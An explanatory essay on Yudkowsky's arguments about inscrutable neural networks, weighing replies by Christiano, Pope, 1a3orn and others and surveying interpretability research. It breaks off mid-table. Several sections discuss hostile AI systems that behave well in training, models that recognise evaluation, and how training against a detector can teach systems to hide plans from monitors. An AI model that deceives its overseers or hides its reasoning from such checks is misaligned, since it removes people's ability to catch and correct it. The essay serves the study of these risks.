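Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that, above some level of ability, systems with a very wide range of motives would do well in training, because doing well preserves their influence. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky had called Christiano one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas, but said the ideas were all wrong.

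Good behaviour in training therefore cannot prove a system safe, but this doesn't mean the system is probably dangerous. To show that it is, Yudkowsky needs a further argument about which inner workings training tends to produce, and his main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their goal, and humans invented contraception.

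Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the whole current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme, he expects it would break down only far beyond current human abilities. Breeders can shape traits without reading genes, so if the comparison holds, people can instil an inner property they can't inspect.

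He calls this conclusion tentative, and one commenter who agreed with almost everything else in the post was "pretty uncertain" about it. Dogs also don't know that they are in a breeding programme, whereas item 17 is about systems that might. Still, the objection deserves an answer. A LessWrong commenter looked for MIRI's answer in the online material for the 2025 book and did not find one.

In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky pointed out that humans evolved to want foods like honey but ended up wanting ice cream, which did not exist when they evolved. Optimising for one thing on the outside had produced a different thing on the inside. He asked whether anyone could even address this in "giant inscrutable matrices of floating point numbers that nobody understands at all", and suggested that people might need a different methodology. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance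 of doom at about 5%, criticised this evolutionary argument in a 2023 response to the interview.

Pope saw no need for one. People try ice cream, their inborn reward circuits respond, and they come to want more of it. He concluded that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this is hard, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. The rule also covers only actions that developers can recognise as bad, so it doesn't address the hostile system in item 17, which is rewarded for good actions.

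His other objection is stronger. Evolution adjusted genes, which set up a brain that then did its own learning, and each generation had to start learning from scratch, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that hold what an AI has learned. Humans who grew up around ice-cream shops were therefore new learners in a new environment, so their tastes are weak evidence about what one trained network will do when its circumstances change.

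Item 17 also makes Yudkowsky's view harder to test. If a hostile system would also behave well, then good behaviour is little evidence against him. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) question the evidence in the book he wrote with Soares, and say its title would lead a reader to expect plenty. Looking inside a network is one of the few ways to get evidence that could support either side.

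### Reading the network and answering the question

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim in the first sentence of item 25 that "we've got no idea" what goes on inside the matrices was false when he published it. Researchers had already found neurons that respond to curves, for instance. Christiano calls him unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field". But Christiano also considers the problem hard and thinks many people are unreasonably optimistic about it. He says he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had made his claims with moderate confidence.

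By 2025 Yudkowsky was wording the claim more carefully. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares write that people are "currently bad at reading AIs' thoughts", and that the professionals who study the question openly admit this. This version is much harder to dispute. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems.

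Even if researchers became quite good at reading networks, the question in item 25, whether the system was planning to kill people, would remain. Yudkowsky's premise is that a plan could be somewhere they haven't looked. If they could explain 95% of a network's computation and found nothing alarming, the other 5% might still contain a plan. Partial reading is therefore more useful for detecting a dangerous system than for confirming that a system is safe, because finding a plan in the first 5% they examined would be enough to tell them not to run the system.

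Researchers don't necessarily have to read everything in a network before they can learn anything from it. A detector for hostile plans might work by picking up some reliable trace of them, much as a smoke alarm detects a fire without explaining it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people in the AI industry, including a few heads of laboratories, have made a similar argument to them. The argument is that an AI that is going to deceive its operators must at some point think that deceiving them would be useful. People with full access to the network could catch that thought, and if there are too many thoughts for people to check, other AIs could check them.

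The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement responds to the last step by arguing that if brilliant scientists cannot tell what a system is thinking, a weak AI probably can't either, and an AI clever enough to do it might itself be dangerous. That worry is reasonable for a monitor working alone, but less persuasive for one given a narrow task and many examples, since people routinely build machines that beat them at narrow tasks.

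The supplement also discusses chains of thought, the reasoning that many models since late 2024 have written out before answering. Yudkowsky and Soares find these much more readable than the rest of the network, but also misleading, with plenty of places for an AI to hide what it doesn't want people to see. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, an essay by an interpretability researcher, lists several promising checks, including having a second language model read the chain of thought. With such checks, researchers would not have to answer Yudkowsky's question by reading matrices alone. The writer concedes that methods based on inputs and outputs have clear problems, since models can already tell when someone is evaluating them, but thinks "clever tricks" could strengthen these methods considerably.

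### After the alarm

If a detector did work, a careful company could examine its newest system, find a plan to kill everyone, and refuse to run the system. Yudkowsky gives two reasons in item 26 why this might not save anyone.

The first is a less careful competitor. In his example, DeepMind refuses, and Facebook AI Research destroys the world two years later. He had told a longer version in the 2021 chat, in which DeepMind builds the system first and somebody else has one within a year. If that is Anthropic, it may hold back too, but after another two years the technology starts to reach Facebook, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another. Even if the first three groups show restraint, he wrote, the fourth will go ahead. He chose the names for illustration, and the argument requires only one capable group that doesn't believe the warning.

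The chance that every group refuses falls as the number of groups grows. If each of ten groups has a 90% chance of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is about 35%. But the groups might not decide independently. A hostile plan that one company has found and published could alarm all ten, along with the governments that regulate them. A law or treaty would also bind groups that would not otherwise have held back.

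Christiano lists "convincingly demonstrating the risk posed by unaligned AI" among the things aligned AI systems could do to make the world safer, and says no single act has to be decisive. He admits that restrictive government policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival. But he also sees a good chance that the world would respond "in a totally unproductive way" even if everyone agreed about the danger. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and COVID made him less confident.

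Yudkowsky had already heard a version of this reply in 2021, when a participant in the chat asked about encouraging public fear of AI research. He asked what that would achieve, since a delay of three months, or even two years, would help little if nobody used the time to solve alignment. Another participant said that lack of public support had surely slowed human genetic modification by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that public fear is powerful but nobody can direct it, and that officials might treat it as a reason to build AGI before other countries did. In a preface to the transcript, he added that this kind of gloom can be self-fulfilling, and that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world.

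A detector would be more valuable under his later position than under item 26. By 2025, he and Soares were arguing that humanity should "back off from the challenge" of building superintelligence. Documented evidence of an AI's plan to kill everyone would be extremely useful to anyone who wants governments to impose that.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would act on a warning, and their example is the Titan submersible. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another page of the supplement, they describe how the tourism company OceanGate fitted the craft with acoustic sensors and strain gauges to warn of hull damage. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the gauges recorded a permanent change in strain, but nobody at the company recognised an emergency. The Titan made several more dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing all five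 people aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI companies had also not meaningfully reacted to the warning signs they had received by the time of writing.

The comparison has limits. Interpreting a shift in the hull's strain takes an expert, whereas anyone can understand a plan to kill everyone if they believe the translation. Ignorance also wasn't OceanGate's only problem, since its director of marine operations told senior management in 2018 that the design was unsafe, and the company fired him. Outside regulation can help with that kind of failure even when nobody fully understands the hull.

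Yudkowsky's second reason in item 26 is that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill people does not let anyone build a high-strength one that isn't. The supplement compares this with hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up answers. Everyone can see it happen, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, no engineer can remove the part responsible.

But this shows only that detection is insufficient. Engineers often improve things they can't explain by trying variations and keeping whatever works, and a detector would let them do that here. Suppose one training recipe produces 100 hostile systems in every 1,000 and another produces 20. If the detector catches nine in ten, it gives 90 alarms for the first and 18 for the second, so developers can choose the better recipe without knowing why it is better. Christiano accepts that alignment must work on the first critical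 try but rejects the claim that nobody can learn from experiments beforehand, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two. He also doubts that developers will face a sudden jump from medium to high strength, because he expects them to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases.

Choosing recipes this way could fail because the second recipe might also produce 100 hostile systems, with 18 setting off alarms and 82 going undetected.

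### Training against a detector

Item 27 is about that possibility. Yudkowsky writes that when developers optimise against a detector of "unaligned thoughts", they get partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. The size of the problem depends on what developers do when the detector flags a thought.

Suppose developers train 1,000 systems, 100 of them hostile. The detector catches 90 of the hostile ones and gives no false alarms. If the developers discard those 90, they have 910 systems left, of which 10 are hostile. The hostile share has dropped from 10% to about 1.1%, so a system picked at random is about a ninth as likely to be hostile as before.

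All 910 remaining systems have passed the detector, so its readings no longer distinguish the 10 hostile ones from the 900 safe ones. Running it again would help if it missed the 10 by chance, but not if it missed them because of how they work. A different detector that also catches nine in ten, and whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, would reduce the 10 to 1. This is the logic of the "Swiss cheese" model that Wiblin says Nanda favours, in which several imperfect safeguards catch what the others miss.

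Now suppose the developers keep the 90 caught systems and train each one until the alarm stops. The alarm may stop because the system has become safe, or because it is still hostile in a form that the detector misses. Gradient descent can produce either result, because it selects changes only by whether they reduce the alarm.

| What happens to the 90 caught systems | Hostile | Total | Hostile share |
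|---|---|---|---|
| Developers discard them | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| Retraining makes all 90 safe | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Retraining makes 45 safe and 45 learn to hide | 55 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| All 90 learn to hide | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

Retraining is slightly better than discarding if it works perfectly. If even one of the 90 learns to hide, the advantage is gone. In the worst case, the developers are back at 10%, and the detector that used to catch 90 of the 100 hostile systems now catches none. The detector flags nothing in any row, so the developers can't use it to tell which row they are in.

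This arithmetic doesn't show which of the last three rows is realistic. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement leans towards the last, because Yudkowsky and Soares think it is "far easier" to train an AI to fool monitoring tools than to make it want a good future. In an older interview, *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra left open whether a model that its trainers catch only some of the time would learn that honesty works better, or that deception works if it is careful.

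In 2023 Pope criticised Yudkowsky's habit of comparing alignment with computer security, and his objections are relevant here. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer soon blocks almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. Pope argued that training has no such attacker. If a technique gives an AI good values 99% of the time, gradient descent will not adapt to defeat it. This is convincing for a detector that developers use only to discard systems, since nothing in training depends on its readings. It is weaker once developers make those readings part of the training score. Even without an attacker, gradient descent will then produce a system that the detector misses if that is the easiest way to lower the score.

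A few rounds of light retraining may not produce elaborate concealment in a system that started out mostly benign, but millions of rounds might. Developers can also keep a second detector out of training and use it to test the systems afterward. With the numbers above, if retraining had made all 90 systems safe, a fresh detector that caught nine in ten would raise 9 alarms. If half had learned to hide their plans, it would raise about 50. The test fails if whatever hides a plan from the first detector also hides it from the second.

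Christiano would count such refinements in his favour. He cites the use of interpretability tools in training as an example of Yudkowsky objecting to one version of a project and then dismissing all of it. He argues that future researchers can choose the details, so a pessimist has to show that no choice will work. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another researcher's account of Olah's thinking, distinguishes using interpretability as a final check from making it part of the training objective, and describes both a benefit and a risk of the latter.

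People who agree about how well the detector works can still disagree about its value, partly because they disagree about how many systems are hostile. The example assumed 100 hostile systems in 1,000, but Yudkowsky expects nearly all powerful systems built with present methods to be deadly. If 990 of the 1,000 were hostile, the same detector would catch 891. Discarding those would leave 99 hostile systems and 10 safe ones, so about 91% of the remaining systems would be hostile. Discarding improves the odds of picking a safe system tenfold in both cases, but that makes a remaining system fairly safe only if most systems were safe to begin with.

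### Alien contents

In item 33, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking, "not only because the matrices are opaque" but because what lies behind them is very likely "incredibly alien". These claims are independent, since an opaque network could use familiar concepts and a network that people can inspect could use alien ones. Opacity is therefore no evidence that a network's concepts are strange. But if they are strange, better tools for finding features will reveal many that people have no words for.

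Strangeness would make a detector for hostile plans harder to build, because the people building it have to know what such a plan looks like inside the system. It would not make the system hostile either.

Christiano thinks the question is "very unclear" and calls Yudkowsky's confidence wild. AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting what people write, even if language captures only a little of human thought. Most of their scientific knowledge might come from explicit reasoning and experiments that a human scientist could follow. They are also fast and cheap, so they could transform the world and take over much of alignment work before they understood much that humans don't.

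Pope challenged the picture behind the claim, Yudkowsky's description on Bankless of the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. He replied that the minds people can actually build fill very little of that space. A thread winding through a room passes through three dimensions, but a single number, the distance along the thread, locates any point on it. Similarly, the possible results of one training method Pope cited vary in at most 40 dimensions, inside a space of about 30 million. He acknowledged that ordinary training is much less restrictive, but he expected the number of dimensions to remain tiny compared with that of the whole space.

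Low dimension suggests only that AI systems will resemble one another. To argue that they will also resemble people, Pope pointed out that developers train them mostly on human text, and that the systems learn as he thinks brains do, mainly by prediction with a small amount of reward. These are good reasons to expect some overlap in concepts, and researchers have since looked for it inside real networks.

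A detector for deception may work even if few of a system's concepts match human ones. The system could have thousands of unfamiliar concepts about proteins or prime numbers without making a plot against its developers harder to recognise. To deceive people, it needs some representation of what they believe and what they would do if they found out, and human writing is full of examples of both. Yudkowsky could answer that a powerful system might spread those ideas over many concepts, none of which means "deceive" by itself.

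## Whether another kind of AI would have been easier to understand

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that survival would probably require AI not made of giant inscrutable arrays, but he did not say what it should be made of instead. He also named no alternative in a 2022 tweet about making AI secure against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a system's restrictions. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes assumed that Yudkowsky had an alternative in mind but could not work out what it was.

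Byrnes asked whether the human-written source code of such an AI would contain ordinary facts, such as that tyres are usually black. If it did, the code would be enormous, because it would also have to cover the many kinds of tyre, the tyres that are not black, and the black ones that stop looking black when muddy. If the code left such facts out, it would have to be an algorithm that learned them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, which Yudkowsky has always counted as inscrutable.

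People who replied to Byrnes suggested several things Yudkowsky could have meant. Hand-written knowledge is the least likely, because he had criticised such projects for years. He might have wanted a learning algorithm that people understood well enough to prove things about. By one account of his institute's early plans, a small team would work out the mathematics of an AI that rewrites its own program while keeping its original goals. Nobody would have needed to understand the finished program, because the proof would have covered it. Or he might have wanted an algorithm that stores what it learns in a known format, so that a person could inspect any of a billion concepts and see what it was for.

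Another suggestion was that an unreadable model of the world is acceptable as long as the system's goals are readable. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, has roughly this form, with one part that predicts what will happen and another that scores the outcomes. But the goals have to refer to things in the model. Suppose someone wants a heating system to keep the kitchen at 20 degrees, and the system's model of the house is a neural network. The goal is readable, but the system can't use it until somebody finds which mixture of the network's numbers represents the kitchen's temperature. For the goal of leaving people unharmed, somebody would have to find what represents people and harm. This is less work than reading the whole model, but it still requires working out what some of the network's numbers mean.

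### Knowledge written by hand

Yudkowsky probably did not want an AI of hand-written facts, but people have built such systems, so there is some evidence about how readable they are. Expert systems, which were popular in the 1970s and 1980s, apply rules that programmers collect from human specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford University program, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. When it asked a doctor a question, the doctor could ask why and see the rule it was applying, a more direct explanation than anyone can get from the weights of GPT-3.

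The rules did not include the reasons behind them, though. One ruled out tetracycline for children under eight but omitted the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor could tell from the rule what MYCIN would do, but not whether an unusual case justified an exception.

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, extended the approach from specialist fields to common sense. Byrnes cites an "obituary" of the project by Yuxi Liu, and thinks a system of this kind would become basically inscrutable because the world is so complicated. This seems only half right. Anyone can look up what Cyc contains about tyres, however many other entries there are, but it is hard to predict what the program will conclude when thousands of entries, each with its exceptions, bear on one question.

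Hand-written systems failed mainly because they could not do enough. A rule such as "if the milk is in the fridge, open the fridge" is no use to a robot until something has turned its camera image into "milk" and "fridge", and nobody found a workable set of rules for that step. By the 1990s, researchers in computer vision and language were getting better results from statistical methods, which learn from examples and store what they learn as numbers.

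Combining a neural network with readable rules does not make the network readable. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, searches through possible moves and uses a network to evaluate the positions it reaches. *limits to legibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that anyone can follow the search, since it is a sequence of board positions. The network's evaluations draw on a huge number of past games, and tracing a particular evaluation to particular games is extremely difficult. AlphaGo could therefore present some of its reasoning, "but not the most important part".

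No hand-written system ever became capable enough to show whether it would have stayed readable. The history also doesn't show whether a machine could learn from examples and still store its knowledge in a form people can read.

### Numbers with names

Some simple learning systems store their knowledge in a form people can read. The naive Bayes spam filter, for example, sorts email by counting words. Suppose "lottery" appears in 2% of spam and 0.02% of other mail, while "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of other mail. Then "lottery" multiplies the odds of spam by 100, and "meeting" divides them by 10. If half of all mail is spam, a message with both words has 10 to 1 odds of being spam, or a 91% chance.

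The filter learned those percentages from old mail, as GPT-3 learned its weights from text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the filter would hold 100,000 percentages, and a person could look up any of them and know what it meant.

The drawback is that the filter treats every word separately, so it gives "free" the same weight in "free money" as in "free on Tuesday". A designer could add numbers for every pair of words, but 50,000 words make about 1.25 billion pairs and 21 trillion sets of three. Most of those combinations never occur in anyone's mail, so the filter would have no examples of them to count. A neural network avoids this problem by forming its own intermediate quantities, each of which can combine many words. These make the network more capable than the filter, but they have no names to show what they represent.

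John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that even when the parts of a system have names, the names mislead people. His example is a diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, either of those can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to understand, but the calculation doesn't use them, so the program would behave the same way if they were replaced with random strings. The same calculation could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

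For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, which a label does not do. A programmer can call a variable "tree" without knowing whether it reliably tracks trees. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, because people who have no labels to reassure them at least notice that they don't understand the system.

He is right about labels, but Pearl's diagrams also have a useful structure. If the season has four values and everything else is either true or false, the whole sprinkler model needs 17 numbers. A table listing the chance of every combination would need 63. Each of the 17 is a probability with its own meaning, such as the chance that the pavement is wet when it has rained and the sprinkler is off. If someone deleted the labels, a patient observer could restore them, starting with the season, which is the only variable that has four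 values and changes every three months.

A reader of Wentworth's post objected to its title for a similar reason. The reader argued that a probabilistic model that solves a problem with 5 numbers is easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000, but that nobody can read either model if one has a trillion numbers and the other a quadrillion. The reader suggested the milder claim that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too", and expected them to become so if anyone scaled them up to general intelligence.

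Even a linear model, which just adds up weighted inputs, can be hard to read. *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015) discusses this problem in models whose inputs are closely related, as they often are when there are thousands or millions of them. For example, a model that estimates a kitchen's temperature from two thermometers side by side could give them weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or of 5 and −4. Both versions give the same estimate whenever the thermometers agree, but the −4 seems to mean that a higher reading on the second thermometer indicates a colder kitchen. The article questions whether deep learning is any less interpretable than linear models in such cases.

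Readable formats work best when the designer already knows which quantities matter. Brenden Lake and colleagues built a program that recognises handwritten characters by working out the pen strokes that made them. People can understand its internal descriptions because they already think of letters as strokes. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for everything in GPT-3's training text.

### The case for matrices

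*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the pseudonymous 1a3orn, goes further than Wentworth and argues that a better alternative is probably impossible. It begins with the idea that general intelligence may require a very large number of simple, similar, connected units. Humans evolved bigger heads even though this made childbirth dangerous. Flying animals, which need light skulls, evolved smaller neurons and packed them more densely. Engineers spent years building specialised systems for speech, translation and images, and then simple programs made of connected units overtook them within a few years.

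1a3orn admits that this isn't proof, and asks doubters what their own theory predicts. The evidence from engineering is more persuasive than the evidence from evolution. Evolution can only modify what it already has, so it can miss useful designs such as wheels. Most animals also inherited neurons from distant common ancestors, so intelligent species are not independent tests of every possible design. Engineers were free to try anything, and the other designs they tried did lose to neural networks. But they were mostly competing on performance, and they rarely gave up much of it to make a system easier to understand.

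1a3orn argues that if intelligence needs many connected units, matrices are the easiest known version to inspect. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, and researchers find systems without a common clock much harder to follow. If engineers stored the weights in physical components instead of digital files, even reading the strength of one connection might be a large undertaking. These are good reasons to be glad that AI companies didn't copy the brain more closely. But 1a3orn compares matrices here only with worse options, and accepts in the essay that people can find ways to make present systems more interpretable.

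1a3orn thinks the next argument, that the difficulty comes from what a model has learned, probably holds even if those two fail. An image model builds up from lines and curves to eyes and faces, but language covers everything people can describe, including things that do not exist. 1a3orn therefore predicts "with high confidence" that any equally good system would be hard to read at first.

Some of the difficulty must come from the subject matter, since no full account of what GPT-3 learned could be short. But a long text can still be easy to read. Nobody can summarise a telephone directory, because the numbers follow no pattern, yet anyone can use one. Compressing a directory file preserves the information but turns the text into gibberish for anyone who opens it. Superposition similarly saves space and makes a network's contents harder to read, whatever they are about.

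The essay's final argument is that inscrutability is a fact about people, not networks. 1a3orn imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, speaks of the "giant inscrutable movements" of the stars, and suggests looking for a different method. The astronomer would have been describing his own ignorance, and his advice would have led students away from the tables Johannes Kepler used to discover the laws of planetary motion.

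Kepler's success counts against the rest of the essay, because his laws replaced the tables. With those laws and six numbers for each planet, an astronomer can calculate positions that Brahe never recorded and see where every answer comes from. If researchers understood a language model equally well, they could write a readable program, with named parts, that does what the model does. So if everything can be understood, as the essay maintains, a readable system of equal ability must be possible.

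1a3orn could reply that the readable program would come after years of work on the matrices, and that the essay only predicts how hard a system is to interpret at first. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the disagreement with Yudkowsky about whether people will learn to read the matrices in time. 1a3orn concedes in the essay that the lack of an easier alternative could be "very bad news" for anyone who expects powerful AI soon and is pessimistic about interpretability.

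Planets may also have been a lucky case, since a few laws, such as Kepler's, cover all their movements. A language model might consist largely of unrelated facts and habits that no short set of laws could explain. The best possible explanation would then be a long list, like a telephone directory, useful mainly to someone who knew what to look up.

### Short programs and restricted ones

A readable system might not have to come last if someone could write a short program for intelligence and understand every line of it. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, thinks a fairly short one is possible but expects that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One of his reasons is a theorem by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who proved that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex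 itself. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence.

The theorem implies that such a predictor must be long, but not that it must be unreadable. Wyeth argues for unreadability by appealing to compression. Fully compressed data looks random because it has no pattern left, and he pictures deep knowledge as compressed that tightly. A designer who cared about readability could use less compression and more storage. Wyeth may not mean to rule this out, since he calls his argument intuitive speculation "with scattered mathematical justification".

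His point about safety is harder to answer. A short program that pursues the wrong goal is no safer than a long one, and its goal may be no easier to identify. A transformer's training objective fits on one line, but it does not determine what the trained model will try to do. Wyeth still hopes that a deeper understanding of intelligence will lead to much safer designs, because people could choose more wisely what a system optimises. A reader of *Glass box learners want to be black box* agreed that understanding a design can rule out particular failures, but warned that "often it just means you know how the AI will kill you".

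Someone who replied to Byrnes thought Yudkowsky was making a point from computer security in his tweet. Engineers who need a secure program restrict how they write it so that the result is easy to check, instead of starting with any program that works and trying to secure it later.

The Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an unrestricted program will stop. It concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 6, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians suspect that every starting number eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved it. So nobody can guarantee that a three-line program that applies the rule until it reaches 1 will always stop. A program that repeats steps only in loops with a fixed number of repetitions always stops.

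The argument works best for properties that people can define exactly, such as stopping. Nobody has an exact definition of the requests an AI should refuse, so even a very tidy AI might not be provably resistant to jailbreaks. Restrictions can also rule out useful programs that need loops of unknown length. But a restriction can be worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to a proof. Developers could keep transformers and gradient descent, and change the training so that it produces networks that are easier to read.

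### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero. A zero weight amounts to a missing connection. In GPT-3, each hidden unit in a feed-forward step has 12,288 incoming weights. If all but ten of them were zero, a researcher could write a short list of everything that affects the unit.

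The zeros also make single coordinates more meaningful. Replacing two numbers in an ordinary transformer's residual stream with their sum and difference need not change its output. But a later step that used only the first number would then have to recover it by adding half the sum to half the difference, which takes two nonzero weights instead of one. A network that must keep most of its weights at zero can make few such changes. Gao and colleagues also found that the activations in the residual stream became sparser as they made the weights sparser.

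To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one (a transformer without the forced zeros) that predicted text about as well. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned both models to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about a sixteenth the size of the dense model's. When the researchers disabled only the parts in a circuit, performance on the task fell severely, which is good evidence that they had found the parts that mattered. The circuits are still approximations. The researchers could make one as accurate as they liked, but only by including more connections.

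This is evidence against 1a3orn's claim that the apparent inscrutability of these systems has "little-to-nothing to do with deep learning". Two networks predicted text about equally well, but one was much easier to analyse, so the difficulty cannot come only from the text. The result concerns simple behaviours in models much less capable than the best transformers, so it does not refute the essay's prediction about systems that match them. A circuit one-sixteenth the size of a very large one could also still be too large for anyone to understand.

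*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights, which in a dense network often belong to several circuits. The experiments covered a sparse OpenAI model for computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model with 70 million weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models.

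The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, which inflates the total. If 999 of every 1,000 weights were zero, 99.9% of the network would count as explained before anyone had studied the rest. The share of nonzero weights that have been explained is more informative. Scale is another reason for caution, since GPT-3 has 2,500 times as many weights as Pythia-70m.

Making a network easier to read also makes it less capable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports only that weight-sparse transformers retain "some language modeling capability". Gradient descent cannot use the weights that are forced to be zero, so a sparse network generally has to be wider to match a dense one, and a wider network needs more computation. For example, a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns in which one weight in a thousand is nonzero has 100,000 working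 weights, about as many as a full matrix with 316 rows and columns. Ordinary matrix multiplication needs a thousand times as much arithmetic for the larger matrix, because it multiplies by the zeros as well. Skipping the zeros would save most of that work, but today's AI chips do this efficiently only when the zeros fall in regular patterns.

A company might avoid some of the cost by keeping its dense model and training a sparse one to help explain it. Gao and colleagues tried this using "bridges", linear maps that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mix of layers from the two models would still predict text well. A researcher could then look for a circuit in the sparse model and use the bridges to find the corresponding activations in the dense one. The two models might still reach the same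 prediction in different ways, so the researcher would have to test any explanation on the dense model.

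## What researchers have managed to read inside neural networks

Most interpretability researchers study networks that nobody trained to be readable. They start from either the weights or the activations, and they test their explanations in different ways. The earliest successes were explanations of single circuits in very small transformers.

### Two small circuits

An induction head is a circuit that repeats patterns from earlier in a text. If "A B" appears in the text and "A" appears again later, the circuit makes "B" more likely as the next token. In an example from Quanta Magazine (2022), a text mentions a Doctor Gigamuru, and the circuit makes "Gigamuru" more likely after the next "Doctor".

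Two attention heads in different layers do this together. The first copies information from each token to the token after it, so the network's list of numbers for "Gigamuru" also records that "Doctor" came before. When "Doctor" appears again, the second head finds the token with that record, "Gigamuru", and raises its score. A one-layer transformer cannot contain this circuit because the second head uses the first head's output.

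Researchers at Anthropic worked out how induction heads operate from the weights of two-layer transformers with no feed-forward steps. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then studied 34 transformers, including much larger ones. They identified induction heads by giving each model the same sequence of random tokens twice. No model could have memorised such a sequence in training, so a head that favours the correct next token on the second pass must be using the first pass.

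Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads do more than copy. Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, an effect called in-context learning. The researchers measured it by comparing a model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. The ability appeared abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted too. They also disabled heads one by one, more than 50,000 times in all.

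Olsson and colleagues found strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning in small models without feed-forward steps. For large models, they rated their evidence as medium and only correlational. To produce most in-context learning in large models, the heads would also have to match patterns loosely, for example by treating a French word as a repeat of its English equivalent. The researchers saw heads do this but could not show how.

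Nelson Elhage, one of the researchers, told Quanta that the circuit was doing something "a little more like abstract reasoning". Yudkowsky, however, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that induction heads are not what makes transformers smart. He is right about literal copying, which cannot explain how a model tells a new joke. But if the larger claim is correct, looser versions of the circuit account for much of a model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples, an ability most people would call smart.

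Yudkowsky's question on the forecasting site Manifold, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern...?*, later set out what would impress him. To count, the pattern must be inside a language model and have a meaning that AI and cognitive science did not know in 2006. Yudkowsky is the judge. One example he gives of work that falls short is by researchers who claimed to have found where a model stored the Eiffel Tower's location and could make the model place the tower in Rome. Programmers were writing such facts by hand long before 2006. Even a perfect explanation of a circuit would fail his test if the circuit only did what older programs could do. A copy of the page from May 2026 shows a 26% chance of success.

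Nanda, Chan and colleagues came close to a perfect explanation of a neural network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A clock does the same with 12, so four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

The network adds numbers by rotation. The same method works for a smaller problem, 3 + 4 modulo 5. The numbers 0 to 4 sit 72° apart around a circle, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The two angles add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. This is the correct answer, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

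The network stores each number as cosines and sines, and combines them using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then scores each possible answer c with terms of this form:

cos(2πk(3 + 4 − c)/5)

Here k is the number of steps around the circle from one number to the next. With k = 2, consecutive numbers are 144° apart.

| Possible answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
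|---|---|---|---|
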